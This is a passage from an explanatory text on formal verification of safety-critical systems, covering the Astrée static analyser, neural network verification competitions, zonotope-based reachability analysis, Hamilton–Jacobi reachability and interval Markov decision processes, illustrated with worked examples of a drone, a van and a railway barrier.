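The best-known success of the method is Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical C programs that Blanchet and colleagues built, mostly at the École normale supérieure in Paris. It checks for run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow, division by zero and access outside the bounds of an array. Users don't have to write a specification for these errors, because the analyser can derive the conditions to check from the source code. The main test program had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global and static variables.

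The team began with a program from the same family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm on it was false. They traced alarms back to where the analysis had lost information, fixed that step or designed a new domain, and ran the analysis again. Their starting version used intervals plus a "clocked" domain, similar to the log example. The program counts outside events at most once per clock tick, so the domain tracks the difference between each counter and the clock, and a limit on operating time then bounds the counter. The starting version still raised 1,200 false alarms on the main program.

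Octagons and a domain for true-or-false variables removed many of the false alarms, but the digital filters needed another domain. A filter computes each new value from its previous two, and the existing domains could not bound these values. The team found that if the pair of values starts inside a certain ellipse, one round of the filter keeps it there, so they built a domain of ellipses. They thought automatic refinement could not yet make this kind of discovery.

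The refined analyser raised 11 false alarms on the main program and 3 on some versions of it. The analysis took an hour and 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes after the team kept only the 400 of 2,600 octagons that had helped. Cutting the alarms from 1,200 to 11 makes the tool usable, because someone has to show by hand that each remaining alarm is harmless. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5% on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear.

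Later papers report analyses of larger programs. According to *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer*, Astrée analysed a fly-by-wire program of 70,000 lines in 1 hour and another of 380,000 lines in 10.5 hours, with no false alarms. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée analysed Airbus control software of up to a million lines without false alarms. It adds that Astrée accepts many C programs but can't analyse most of them precisely and efficiently, because its abstract domains suit aerospace control code.

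ENS's *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to the method, explains that no tool can always terminate, catch every error and avoid false alarms all at once, because the underlying question is undecidable. Designers can reach zero false alarms only for particular families of programs.

### Neural networks as programs

A trained neural network is also a program, and a simple one, since most networks that people verify have no loops. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up with a constant and applies a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. An analyser can take an interval for each input and compute the resulting intervals one layer at a time. The local condition and the problem with precision are the same as before.

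Suppose a small network in a van receives a braking demand d between 0 and 1 and is meant to cap the command it sends to the brakes. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(d), another computes ReLU(d − 0.5), and the output is the first minus the second. For d up to 0.5 the output equals d, and beyond that it stays at 0.5. The output must never exceed 0.6.

Interval analysis bounds the hidden neurons by [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], which bounds the output by [−0.5, 1] and raises a false alarm. *Linear bound propagation* keeps more information by bounding each neuron above and below by a straight-line function of the input. Since d is never negative, ReLU(d) is d. The other neuron is at least d − 0.5 and at most 0.5·d. The output is therefore at least d − 0.5·d, which is never negative, and at most d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5, so the requirement holds.

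The constant 0 is also a valid lower line for the ReLU, but with it the analysis can only show that the output is at most d, which brings the false alarm back. The leading tools search for good lines by gradient ascent, the same kind of optimisation that trains networks. If the bounds are still too loose, they use *branch and bound*, which splits the problem at the point where a neuron switches on (here d = 0.5) and analyses each part separately. The little network is exactly linear on each side of 0.5, so the analysis loses no precision.

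*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen such tools on 24 main sets of problems. That is up from eight teams and 16 main sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools that combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors did best in both years. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, either proving the property or finding an input that violates it.

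One of the problem sets concerns ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks with 300 neurons each that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified these networks, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. A simple baseline that propagates linear bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139 because its bounds were too loose to establish the other 85.

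A result about ACAS Xu covers only the network's advice for a range of inputs. Proving that two aircraft will miss each other also requires modelling how they move, using the set computations of reachability analysis. Some of the competition's problems include motion. One set tests whether a network keeps a small quadrotor stable, and two tools settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. But to keep the mathematics uniform, the designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. A trained approximation is not an over-approximation, so the proofs don't carry over even to the original equations unless someone also bounds the error.

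Network size is the other limitation. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while large language models have many billions. The properties checked are also narrow, such as whether a classifier gives the same answer when each pixel changes by a tiny amount.

### What these proofs assume

For a program, containment means that every execution the language's rules allow fits the analyser's description. This can be proved as a theorem because the executions and the description are both formal objects. The theorem does not prove that the machine running the program in an aircraft follows the language's rules.

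Blanchet and colleagues' theorem assumes the sizes of the number types on the target machine and the rounding rules of the IEEE 754 standard. The compiler must therefore not merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, because the merged instruction may round slightly differently. The theorem also assumes ranges for a few hardware registers that hold sensor readings, and a maximum operating time. These ranges are a small world model, and an engineer has to justify them as they do the barrier's 1 to 6 seconds. The analysis covers the C source code, not the compiled machine code, and it leaves out physical faults such as a bit flip in memory.

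Astrée rounds its bounds outwards so that they stay sound for floating-point numbers, but Ladner and colleagues note that many neural network verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, which computers do not use. A violation may then exist in exact arithmetic but not in the running program, or the reverse. The competition's rules therefore accept a counterexample that works only to within 0.0001, but do not let it count against another tool's proof. On a set of 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and a tool called Vibecheck refuted 17, and neither received a penalty. These total 51, so the competition must have accepted both a proof and a refutation of at least one property.

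The analyser is itself a program and may have bugs. α,β-CROWN received one penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, received 94. An unfinished newcomer received 955, largely because it wrote out its counterexamples incorrectly. Vibecheck, which its developers had Anthropic's Claude write over two months, came second and received none.

A tool is penalized only when another tool finds a valid counterexample to its claim. On one set of problems about image-recognition networks, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while the overall winner proved 123. The designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to reveal unsound tools as a result. ACT had seven penalties on another set of 72 problems, so its perfect score could reflect a real advance or a bug. Ladner and colleagues would eventually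 like to require every tool to output a proof that an independent program can check, which would settle such cases.

### Features that analysers leave out

Astrée keeps its soundness theorem by restricting the language it analyses. It does not support dynamic memory allocation or recursion, which safety-critical code rarely uses, and it rejects unsupported constructs with an error message. Such restrictions are impractical for most software, and most analysers for it make a different compromise.

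*In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues, 2015) describes that compromise. According to the paper, users expect an analysis to be sound, yet every practical tool that analyses whole programs with reasonable precision and speed is unsound somewhere. The paper calls such an analysis "soundy". Tool builders treat soundness as an engineering choice, while most researchers outside a small group of experts do not realise how common the gaps are. Smaragdakis (2016), one of the co-authors, adds that an analysis proved sound for a simplified model of a language is typically not sound for the full language.

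Bertrand Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives reflection as an example of a feature that tools struggle with. Reflection lets a running program choose which code to run by looking up its name. Suppose the crossing's controller reads the name of a maintenance routine from a settings file and then runs that routine. A sound analyser without information about the file has to allow for every routine in the program, including the one that raises the arm, so it will report alarms almost everywhere. A soundy analyser may skip the call and report that nothing raises the arm while a train is passing. That report is correct for every run in which the file names no routine. If a technician later enters the name of the routine that raises the arm, the real program will have a behaviour that is missing from the analyser's model, and the report will contain no warning of it.

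## Computing containing sets for moving systems: reachability analysis

A program analyser takes the rules for each instruction from the programming language, but for a van, a drone or a power grid, an engineer has to write the rules as equations. The state is a list of real numbers such as position, speed and temperature. *Reachability analysis* tracks a whole set of these states forward in time, much as a program analyser tracks intervals through a loop.

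The *forward reachable set* at a given time contains every state the model can be in at that time, from any allowed start, under any input and any sequence of disturbances. A disturbance is an influence the model does not predict, such as a gust, and the *disturbance set* limits how large it can be. To prove safety up to some time horizon, a tool computes the reachable set for each moment and checks that it does not overlap the unsafe set. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) states the check in this form.

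### A drone beside a mast

Suppose the railway inspects a signal mast with a small drone that hovers 2.5 metres away from it. Let x be the drone's distance in metres from its hover point, counted as positive towards the mast. Each second the controller removes half of this distance, and the wind adds a push of at most 1 metre either way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ/2 + wₖ, with −1 ≤ wₖ ≤ 1.

The drone starts somewhere in [−1, 1]. After one second it is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres from the hover point, after two seconds at most 1.75, and after three at most 1.875. Each bound is half the previous one plus 1, so the bounds climb towards 2 and never pass it. A shorter argument covers all times at once. If the drone is within 2 metres of the hover point now, it will be within 2/2 + 1 = 2 metres a second later, so [−2, 2] serves the same purpose as the stable description of a loop. Because the drone starts inside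 this interval, it stays there and never reaches 2.5 metres.

The proof's arithmetic is correct, but it applies to the real drone only if no gust pushes the drone by more than 1 metre. If real gusts can push it by 1.3 metres, the half-widths climb towards 2.6 metres instead. A drone that starts 1 metre towards the mast and is pushed the same way by four such gusts in a row moves to 1.8, 2.2, 2.4 and then 2.5 metres, where it hits the mast.

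In this model the intervals are exact, since the drone can reach every point in them. That is unusual. For many systems, especially nonlinear ones, computing the exact reachable set is undecidable, as *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) points out, so no program can do it in every case. Tools therefore compute an outer bound, a set that contains the exact one. If the outer bound does not overlap the unsafe set, neither does the exact set. If it does overlap, the exact set may still avoid the unsafe set, and the engineer can tighten the bound or compute an inner bound, which contains only states the model can reach. If the inner bound overlaps the unsafe set, the model can reach an unsafe state.

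### Linear systems and zonotopes

With two or more state variables, a tool needs shapes it can store compactly and move with little computation. The common choice is the *zonotope*, defined by a centre c and vectors g₁, …, gₚ called generators. It contains all points c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ with every β between −1 and 1. In the plane, the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1) around the origin give a square with half-width 1, and adding a third generator (1, 1) stretches the square along its diagonal into a hexagon.

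Take a linear system xₖ₊₁ = A·xₖ + wₖ, where A is a matrix and the disturbance lies in a zonotope W. For each time step the tool does two things:

1. It multiplies the centre and every generator by A. The result is the image of the old set.
2. It adds W. The *Minkowski sum* of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other. For zonotopes, the tool adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators.

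Both operations are exact, and neither requires listing the zonotope's corners, which can number more than 10²⁹ for 100 generators in 50 dimensions.

The list of generators grows at every step, so tools cap it by replacing many short generators with a box around them, which makes the set slightly larger. In the annual ARCH-COMP competition, developers run their verification tools on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), which covers linear systems, lists the caps used for CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. They ranged from 10 generators per dimension for a spacecraft approaching its target to 800 for a convoy of three vehicles.

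Physical systems also move between steps. The sets for the drone cover it only at whole seconds, and a gust could carry it into the mast and back within one second. Tools for continuous time compute one set for each short interval and take the union of them, as *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) describes. The set of everything between two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so the tool has to enclose it in a larger zonotope. *Over-approximating reachable tubes of linear time-varying systems* (2021) gives a method whose error shrinks in proportion to the step length.

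The disturbance may also change during a step. Pushing a swing in time with its motion moves it much further than a constant push of the same strength. *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023* (Althoff, 2023) therefore treats the set that results from constant disturbances as an inner bound only. Allowing for changes can take much more computing time. On a 2026 competition problem about a beam with 2,000 state variables and an uncertain load, the open-source tool JuliaReach took under 4 seconds when the load was unknown but constant and 869 seconds when it could change at any moment. CORA took 37 and 68 seconds.

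### The wrapping effect

Boxes are easier to store than zonotopes, but they can make the computed set too large to be useful. Suppose a system's state starts in a square with half-width 1 centred on the origin and rotates 45 degrees about the origin at each step, roughly as an oscillator's state rotates over time. After one step the square stands on a corner, with its corners √2 from the origin, so the upright box that encloses it has half-width √2. If the tool keeps only this box, the next step rotates the box, and the upright box around that has half-width 2. Each step multiplies the half-width by √2, so after eight steps it is 16. By then the true set has made one full turn and is the original square again, with 1/256 of the area of the box.

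Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*. A zonotope avoids it because the tool rotates the generators directly. The 2014 survey *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* cites Wolfgang Kühn's 1998 paper on computing orbits without wrapping and Antoine Girard's 2005 paper on zonotopes for uncertain linear systems.

Capping the number of generators can bring wrapping back, because the tool replaces the short generators with a box and then rotates it. In a linear system, the tool can avoid this by computing the effects of the starting set and of each disturbance separately, since these effects add up. It carries the starting set and the latest disturbance forward exactly, and boxes a disturbance only when adding it to a running total that it never rotates. The errors then add up instead of multiplying.

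Suppose the turning system also has a disturbance of at most 0.1 along each axis. Drawing a new box around the whole set at every step gives a half-width of about 19.6 after eight steps. The separate computation gives 1.97, which is the true half-width along each axis.

### Nonlinear systems

A nonlinear rule bends a zonotope into a shape that no list of generators can describe. The usual remedy is to replace the rule with a linear one near the current set, bound the resulting error, and add that bound as an extra disturbance.

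Suppose air drag takes v²/1000 off the speed v of a coasting van each second, and the van's speed is between 20 and 40 metres per second. If we write v = 30 + d, with d between −10 and 10, the speed one second later is 29.1 + 0.94d − d²/1000. The tool keeps the linear terms and replaces the last term, which lies between −0.1 and 0, with the interval [−0.1, 0]. The computed range is then 19.6 to 38.5, which contains the true range of 19.6 to 38.4.

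Engineers often drop the last term, but a tool that did so would lose containment. The 2026 competition includes two versions of a problem in which a spacecraft approaches a station, one with the nonlinear equations and one with the standard linearised ones. A proof for the linearised version does not carry over to the nonlinear one.

The error bound grows with the square of the set's width, and a larger error bound makes the next set wider. In a system that drives states apart, the sets can grow faster and faster. In that case, a tool can split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one.

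Continuous time adds a difficulty because the tool has to bound the error over a set it has not computed yet. It starts with a trial bound, computes the step, and checks that the bound was large enough. If the check fails, JuliaReach enlarges the bound or shortens the step and tries again. JuliaReach also replaces the linear rule with a *Taylor model*, a polynomial in the starting values plus an interval for the remaining error. The polynomial can capture curvature, so the interval can stay small.

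### How large a system the tools can handle

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) covers the nonlinear half of the competition. The table gives computation times in seconds for some of the harder problems from both halves. A dash means the tool produced no result for continuous time.

| System | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
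| Heat spreading through a block, linear, no inputs | 125,000 | 1,193 | – |
| Randomly generated linear system with five inputs | 5,000 | 27 | – |
| Spacecraft approach, linear, may abort at any time in 240 minutes | 4 | 239 | – |
| Car following a planned path, nonlinear | 10 | 152 | 32 |
| Two coupled oscillators, nonlinear | 5 | 571 | 0.4 |
| Electricity grid with 14 nodes after a fault, nonlinear | 15, plus 27 algebraic | 299 | – |

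For linear systems without switching, dimension is no longer the main obstacle, although neither tool solved the heat problem with a million variables. The random problems are the best guide to ordinary use because developers cannot tune their tools to them in advance. CORA solved one with 5,000 variables in under half a minute.

The spacecraft has only four variables but took almost nine times as long, because the time when its controller switches to the abort mode is uncertain. CORA therefore has to collect all the states from which the switch could happen and continue from every one of them. With a known abort time, it needed 11 seconds.

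In nonlinear problems, the width of the starting set matters as much as the number of variables. In a seven-variable model of enzyme reactions, widening each variable's starting range from ±0.01 to ±0.1 increased the tool DynIbex's running time from 12 seconds to half an hour. Its final range for one concentration widened from 0.01 to more than 2. For the oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the starting set into 13 pieces and shrink the reachable set by hand along the way, since it would otherwise "explode in size".

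JuliaReach's proof for the car took 32 seconds, but it covers only disturbances that stay constant. The problem allows the disturbances to change at any time, which JuliaReach cannot represent in nonlinear systems, so it treated them as unknown constants. CORA's proof took almost five times as long and covers changing disturbances too.

The grid problem is a standard test case with a fault that lasts 0.03 seconds. CORA took five minutes to show that the grid returns to its starting range within five seconds. None of the other five tools completed the problem, and DynIbex got only half a second into it. A national grid has thousands of nodes. In a separate category, for systems controlled by a neural network, four tools worked on 12 problems (Sasaki, 2026).

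A finite computation can sometimes cover unlimited time, as with the drone's interval [−2, 2]. For one version of the vehicle convoy, CORA enlarged the reachable set at 50 seconds by 1% and checked that the vehicles' later sets returned inside it. The sets computed up to that return therefore contain every state the model can reach afterward.

### Working backwards from the danger

Forward analysis takes the controller as given. An engineer who is still designing one may instead want to compute the *backward reachable tube*, which contains every state from which, whatever the controller does, some disturbance can bring the system into the unsafe set within the horizon. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) uses this definition, which makes the problem a game between the controller and the disturbance.

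Suppose a van is s metres from a closed barrier and moving towards it at v metres per second. The brakes can slow it by up to 6 m/s², and a slope or tailwind can cancel up to 1 m/s² of that. In the worst case, the van slows at 5 m/s² with full braking and needs v²/10 metres to stop. The tube therefore consists of the states with s < v²/10, so at 20 metres per second it begins 40 metres from the barrier. Farther away, the driver can still do anything for the moment, but at exactly 40 metres he must brake as hard as he can.

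Most systems have no such formula. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes a function V of the state instead. V is the closest the system will come to the unsafe set if the controller does its best to keep away and the disturbance does its worst, and it is negative if the system gets inside. The tube is the set of states where V is at most 0. Going backwards in time from the horizon, V satisfies

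∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) = 0,

where f is the rate at which the state changes under control u and disturbance d, so that ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes along the motion. The maximum is the controller's choice and the minimum is the disturbance's reply.

A program solves this on a grid of states. It starts with V equal to the distance from the unsafe set. Then, for each grid point, it finds the control with the best outcome one small time step ahead against the worst disturbance, and updates V. It never lets V rise, because a van that hits the barrier has failed even if it later drives away.

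Memory and computing time grow with the number of grid points. With 51 points along each axis, three state variables need about 133,000 points and four need 6.8 million. Six need 17.6 billion, which take about 70 gigabytes at four bytes per point. The ten-variable car from the competition would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ points and almost 500 petabytes. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) puts the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware.

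*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls the method impractical for real-time use, but Weekly and Bayen have since shown that it can run in real time for small systems. On one workstation graphics card, their solver handles three variables in 9 milliseconds and four variables in 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis, or 220 milliseconds with 51. That is fast enough to recompute a small tube while a robot is moving. They write that "we only move the constants", so the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

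They also describe the tubes as certified, but a grid computation can't guarantee that. The computed tube approaches the true one as the grid gets finer, but on any particular grid it can be too large or too small. With default settings, their tube for a four-variable pursuit problem was about 7% smaller than the one from the standard solver they compared it with. Most of the difference came from how the two programs treat the edge of the grid, and with matching settings they agreed to within 0.6%. A controller that relied on the smaller tube could enter states that the other program classifies as unsafe, and neither program has a proven error bound.

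Neural networks can learn V without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a trained network is only an approximation, like the one used in place of the quadrotor's equations, so its tube may not contain the true tube.

For linear systems, zonotopes avoid the grid but are less suited to the game. If the drone has to be within 2.5 metres of its hover point after a gust that can move it up to 1 metre, it has to be within 1.5 metres before the gust. The tool therefore shrinks the set by the disturbance, whereas forward analysis would enlarge it. This operation is the *Minkowski difference*, and the difference of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope. Yang and Ozay (2021) solve an optimisation problem to find a zonotope inside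 this difference in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*. The approximation has to err inwards because the controller will rely on every state in the set.

### Containing the model and containing the machine

A computed set proves something about a real machine only if the set contains every state the model can reach and the model allows everything the machine can do.

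A mathematical proof can show that the computed set contains every state the model can reach, and the algorithms for linear systems and for bounded remainders come with such proofs. Tools differ in how thoroughly they carry out these proofs. Ariadne and DynIbex include the computer's rounding errors in their bounds. PRoTECT looks for a *barrier certificate*, a function with a level set that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and that the system can't cross. The certificate it found for the oscillators holds only to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ because the underlying solver was numerically unstable.

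No computation can prove that a model contains the real machine because, as Althoff notes, nobody can compute the reachable set of a real system. One can prove that one model contains another by checking that the first model's reachable set encloses the second's. For a real machine, an engineer can only check whether the measurements she has taken lie inside the model's reachable set.

The heated block shows that a proof about a model can be much more accurate than the model itself. The task is to find the peak temperature at the centre of the block to within about 0.0001. The peak is 0.0297 on a mesh of 1,000 points, 0.0172 on 8,000, 0.0116 on 125,000 and 0.0101 on a million. A tool can therefore compute the coarsest model's peak to within that tolerance and still give a figure about three times the finest model's. The coarse meshes overestimate the temperature, which is cautious if the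 block must not overheat. But if a process needed the centre to reach 0.02, the 1,000-point model would wrongly show that it does.

For the drone, the containment depends on gusts staying within the 1-metre limit, which cannot be confirmed by computing a finer set or using a faster computer. An engineer can choose the limit from wind measurements at the mast, but those cover only the days when they were taken.

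## Containment when the model gives probabilities

Wind has no hard upper limit. If the drone's engineer allows for any storm, the reachable set always includes the mast, and if she keeps the limit at 1 metre, some gust will eventually exceed it. She can instead try to prove that the wind pushes the drone into the mast on at most, say, one flight in a hundred. Her model then has to include probabilities. Containment also needs a new definition, because no single flight can show that a probability in the model was too low.

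### A set of distributions for each action

For each state and action, the real system has one probability distribution over next states, and the model has a set of them. Containment means that the real distribution belongs to the model's set. A set with only one distribution fails containment if even one probability is slightly off. A model whose set includes every distribution over the listed outcomes is nondeterministic, like the barrier's model, because it limits which next states are possible without giving their probabilities.

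Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, state the condition for systems with continuous states. They divide the states into finitely many regions. For each region s and action a, they define a set Γ(s, a) of probability distributions over the next region. The abstraction is sound if, for every exact state x in s, the real distribution over the next region after action a is in Γ(s, a).

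The condition that Dalrymple and colleagues give for a sound abstraction, f∘a ⪯ a∘g, also applies to random dynamics. The three maps are

f : X → ΔX, a : X → 𝒫A, g : A → ΔA,

where X contains the real states, A the simplified states, ΔX all distributions over X, and 𝒫A all subsets of A. So f and g now take each state to a distribution over the next one, while a still pairs a real state with its simplified partners. The left side (real step first) and the right side (simplification first) can each produce several distributions over A, because a real state may have several partners. The footnote that contains the definition does not explain ⪯ for this case, but the natural reading is that every distribution on the left also appears on the right.

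If the regions don't overlap, each real state matches exactly one model state, so the real system and the model each produce one distribution. The condition then requires every point in a region to have exactly the model's probabilities, which rarely happens. To be useful, g has to return a set of distributions, as the paper's general definition of a world model allows. The condition is then the same as Gracia and Lahijanian's.

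### The worst-case recursion

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. An *interval MDP* gives a range for each probability instead of a single number. Γ(s, a) is the set of all distributions whose probabilities fall within the ranges for state s and action a.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such models as a game against an imagined opponent called nature. The controller picks an action, and nature picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the controller. Let Vₙ(s) be the chance of harm within n steps from s when both play as well as they can. It is 1 in harmful states, and V₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the other states,

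Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over a of max over p in Γ(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · Vₙ(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. To find the maximum, a program gives every next state the low end of its range, then hands out the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their high ends.

Suppose the drone can pass the mast on side A or side B. The railway has few flights on side A, and estimates a 1% chance of a collision, with an interval of 0.2% to 6%. It has flown past side B for years, and estimates 2%, with an interval of 1.5% to 2.5%. A planner who uses the estimates chooses A. The recursion uses the upper ends of the intervals, 6% and 2.5%, so it gives B, and V₁ is 2.5%.

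Over two passes, the drone may collide on the first, or survive it and collide on the second. Choosing B first gives 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.025, or 4.94%. Choosing A first gives 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.025, or 8.35%, so the recursion chooses B both times and bounds the collision probability at 4.94%. If the true chance on side A is 1%, the railway has picked the more dangerous side, but its published bound still holds. If it is 5%, the planner's figure was too low by a factor of five.

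If the controller follows the recursion's choices, the real drone's chance of harm within n steps from any point in region s is at most Vₙ(s). The proof is by induction on n. With no steps left, the bound holds as long as the regions marked harmful cover every harmful state. Suppose it holds for n steps, and the controller takes its chosen action a with n + 1 steps to go. By containment, the real distribution p over the next region belongs to Γ(s, a). From each next region s′, the chance of harm is at most Vₙ(s′), so the total chance is at most Σ p(s′) · Vₙ(s′). This sum can't exceed its maximum over all distributions in Γ(s, a), which is Vₙ₊₁(s).

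The induction relies on containment at every step. Gracia and Lahijanian allow a different distribution at each step, so the real probabilities may change from one pass to the next as long as they stay within the intervals. If winter winds raise the risk on side B to 4% per pass, the risk over two passes is 7.84%, and the proved bound of 4.94% no longer holds.

Nature also chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action, a condition Suilen and colleagues call *rectangularity*. Suppose any wind that is bad on side A is good on side B. An interval MDP can't represent this link, so for a trip past both sides it combines the worst chance on each, which gives a looser but still sound bound.

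### Where the intervals come from

One reason to use an interval of probabilities is that different points in a region can have different chances of reaching the same target region. Gracia and Lahijanian divide the possible disturbances into classes of known probability and find the reachable set for each class. The lower bound is the total probability of the classes whose reachable sets lie wholly inside the target region, and the upper bound is the total for the classes whose reachable sets touch it.

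Suppose the drone is x metres from its hover point, with x between 0 and 1, and its next position is x/2 + w, where every push w from −1 to 1 metre is equally likely. Dividing the pushes into four classes of width 0.5 gives each class a 25% chance. Pushes from 0.5 to 1 lead to positions from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and no other class takes the drone more than 1 metre from the hover point. The chance of it ending up that far away is therefore between 0% and 25%. Both bounds are exact, since the chance is 0% from x = 0 and 25% from x = 1.

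Separate intervals for each region can also lose information. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, there are five equally likely classes of disturbance, and the fifth always takes the system into region 5 or region 6. The chance of ending up in one of these two regions is therefore at least 20%. But the system may land in either one, so each region's interval starts at 0, and the intervals allow both probabilities to be 0 at once. If a drone is meant to land in either region, its worst-case chance of doing so is then calculated as 0%. This can be avoided by keeping the probability of each class exact and taking the worst case only over where in the reachable set the system ends up. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the result is at least as tight as intervals on the same regions. They assume that the engineer knows both the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbances.

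Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, drop the assumption about the disturbances. Each of their actions steers the system to a fixed target point, so the next state is that point plus the noise, wherever in the region the system started. An action is available only if every point in the region can be steered to the target, which follows the rule of giving the controller too few options. Under a given action, all points in a region therefore have the same probability of reaching each next region, and the only uncertainty is about the noise. The program counts how many of N recorded noise samples would put the next state in each region. It then converts each count into a probability interval using the *scenario approach*, which derives guarantees from samples without assuming the shape of the distribution.

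A simpler sampling bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the observed frequency plus or minus √(ln(2/β)/2N), where N is the number of samples and β is the allowed chance that the interval misses the true value. For 800 samples and a β of one in a billion, the margin is 11.6 percentage points, even for very rare events. With the formula from Badings and colleagues, if none of the 800 samples lands in a region, the probability of landing there is at most 1 − (β/1600)^(1/800), or 3.5%. Getting this bound below 0.1% takes about 32,000 samples.

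Badings and colleagues then assume that a region where no sample lands has probability 0. Keeping the 3.5% would be safer for rare harm, because a gust absent from 800 measurements can still occur on the next flight.

The chance β that any one interval is wrong has to be tiny, because a large model has many intervals and all of them must be right. In one example, where a satellite approaches another in orbit, the model has 158,125 regions and about 6.4 million distinct intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, β can be at most about eight in a billion. The resulting controller had a guaranteed success rate of 56%, and it succeeded 74% of the time in simulation.

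They also compared intervals with single estimates for a drone flying through turbulence, using 10,000 simulated flights for each sample size. With single estimates, the controller succeeded much less often than supposedly guaranteed. With intervals, the guarantee held at every sample size, and it reached the required 75% once there were 3,200 samples. The failure of single estimates is to be expected, because a program that searches for the best action tends to pick actions whose danger the samples happened to understate, like side A. But the noise came from a standard mathematical model of gusts, so the experiment did not test whether measurements from one season represent the next.

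The statistical guarantee requires the samples to be independent and the noise distribution to stay the same over time. Gusts come in windy spells, so 3,200 readings from one calm week contain much less information than 3,200 independent readings would. The recursion lets the probabilities vary within their intervals, but the formula for the intervals does not account for variation. Badings and colleagues note that if the distribution changes over time, the engineer needs separate samples for each time step.

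They also take the drone's equations of motion as given. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build intervals from recorded runs of a system with unknown equations. If the system is nonlinear, the method requires a known upper bound on its *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much the next state can change when the current one changes slightly. The recordings alone can't supply that bound, because the system may change abruptly between two recorded states.

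A result based on samples therefore involves two probabilities. The railway could claim a collision chance of at most 4.94% with 95% confidence. The 95% is how often the sampling method produces correct intervals, if its assumptions hold.

### Sound with respect to the continuous model

David Dalrymple has argued that a finite computation can produce sound probability bounds for a model with a continuum of states. In his view, the risk is that the bounds are too loose to justify deploying a controller, in which case it goes unused and does no damage. He does not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and thinks the harder problem is developing a framework for building world models out of parts.

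Gracia and Lahijanian's condition covers every exact state in each region, so a finite table can soundly bound the chance of harm from uncountably many states. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. A bound of 2.5% per pass grows to 92% over a hundred passes, which is too high to justify flying.

But the bound is sound only with respect to the continuous model. Suppose the engineer's wind distribution assigns zero probability to gusts above 1 metre. Smaller regions bring the bound closer to the continuous model's figure, but that figure still leaves out the gusts that could push the drone into the mast. Going from the continuous model to the finite one can only loosen the bound, so if the bound is wrong for the real drone, the error lies in the engineer's continuous model.

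Replacing chance with choice can also produce an unsafe bound. *Stochastic automata* are models in which events happen after random delays. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) proves that if a tool replaces each random value with an interval and lets the strategy choose within it, the computed maximum probability of reaching a given outcome is at least the true maximum, and the computed minimum is at most the true minimum. If the outcome is a collision, the computed maximum is a safe bound for every strategy. The computed minimum can understate the collision risk under the best achievable controller, because the controller in the model can choose delays that are really random, just as the planner could choose the barrier's imaginary fast mode.

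### Comparing whole runs

An engineer can compare complete runs of two systems instead of checking each step. In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2021) call two systems approximately conformant for a set of requirements if their chances of meeting each requirement differ by less than c. If the real drone and its model are conformant with c at 1%, and the model's collision chance is 2.5%, the real drone's chance is below 3.5%. The result carries over only for the requirements in the set.

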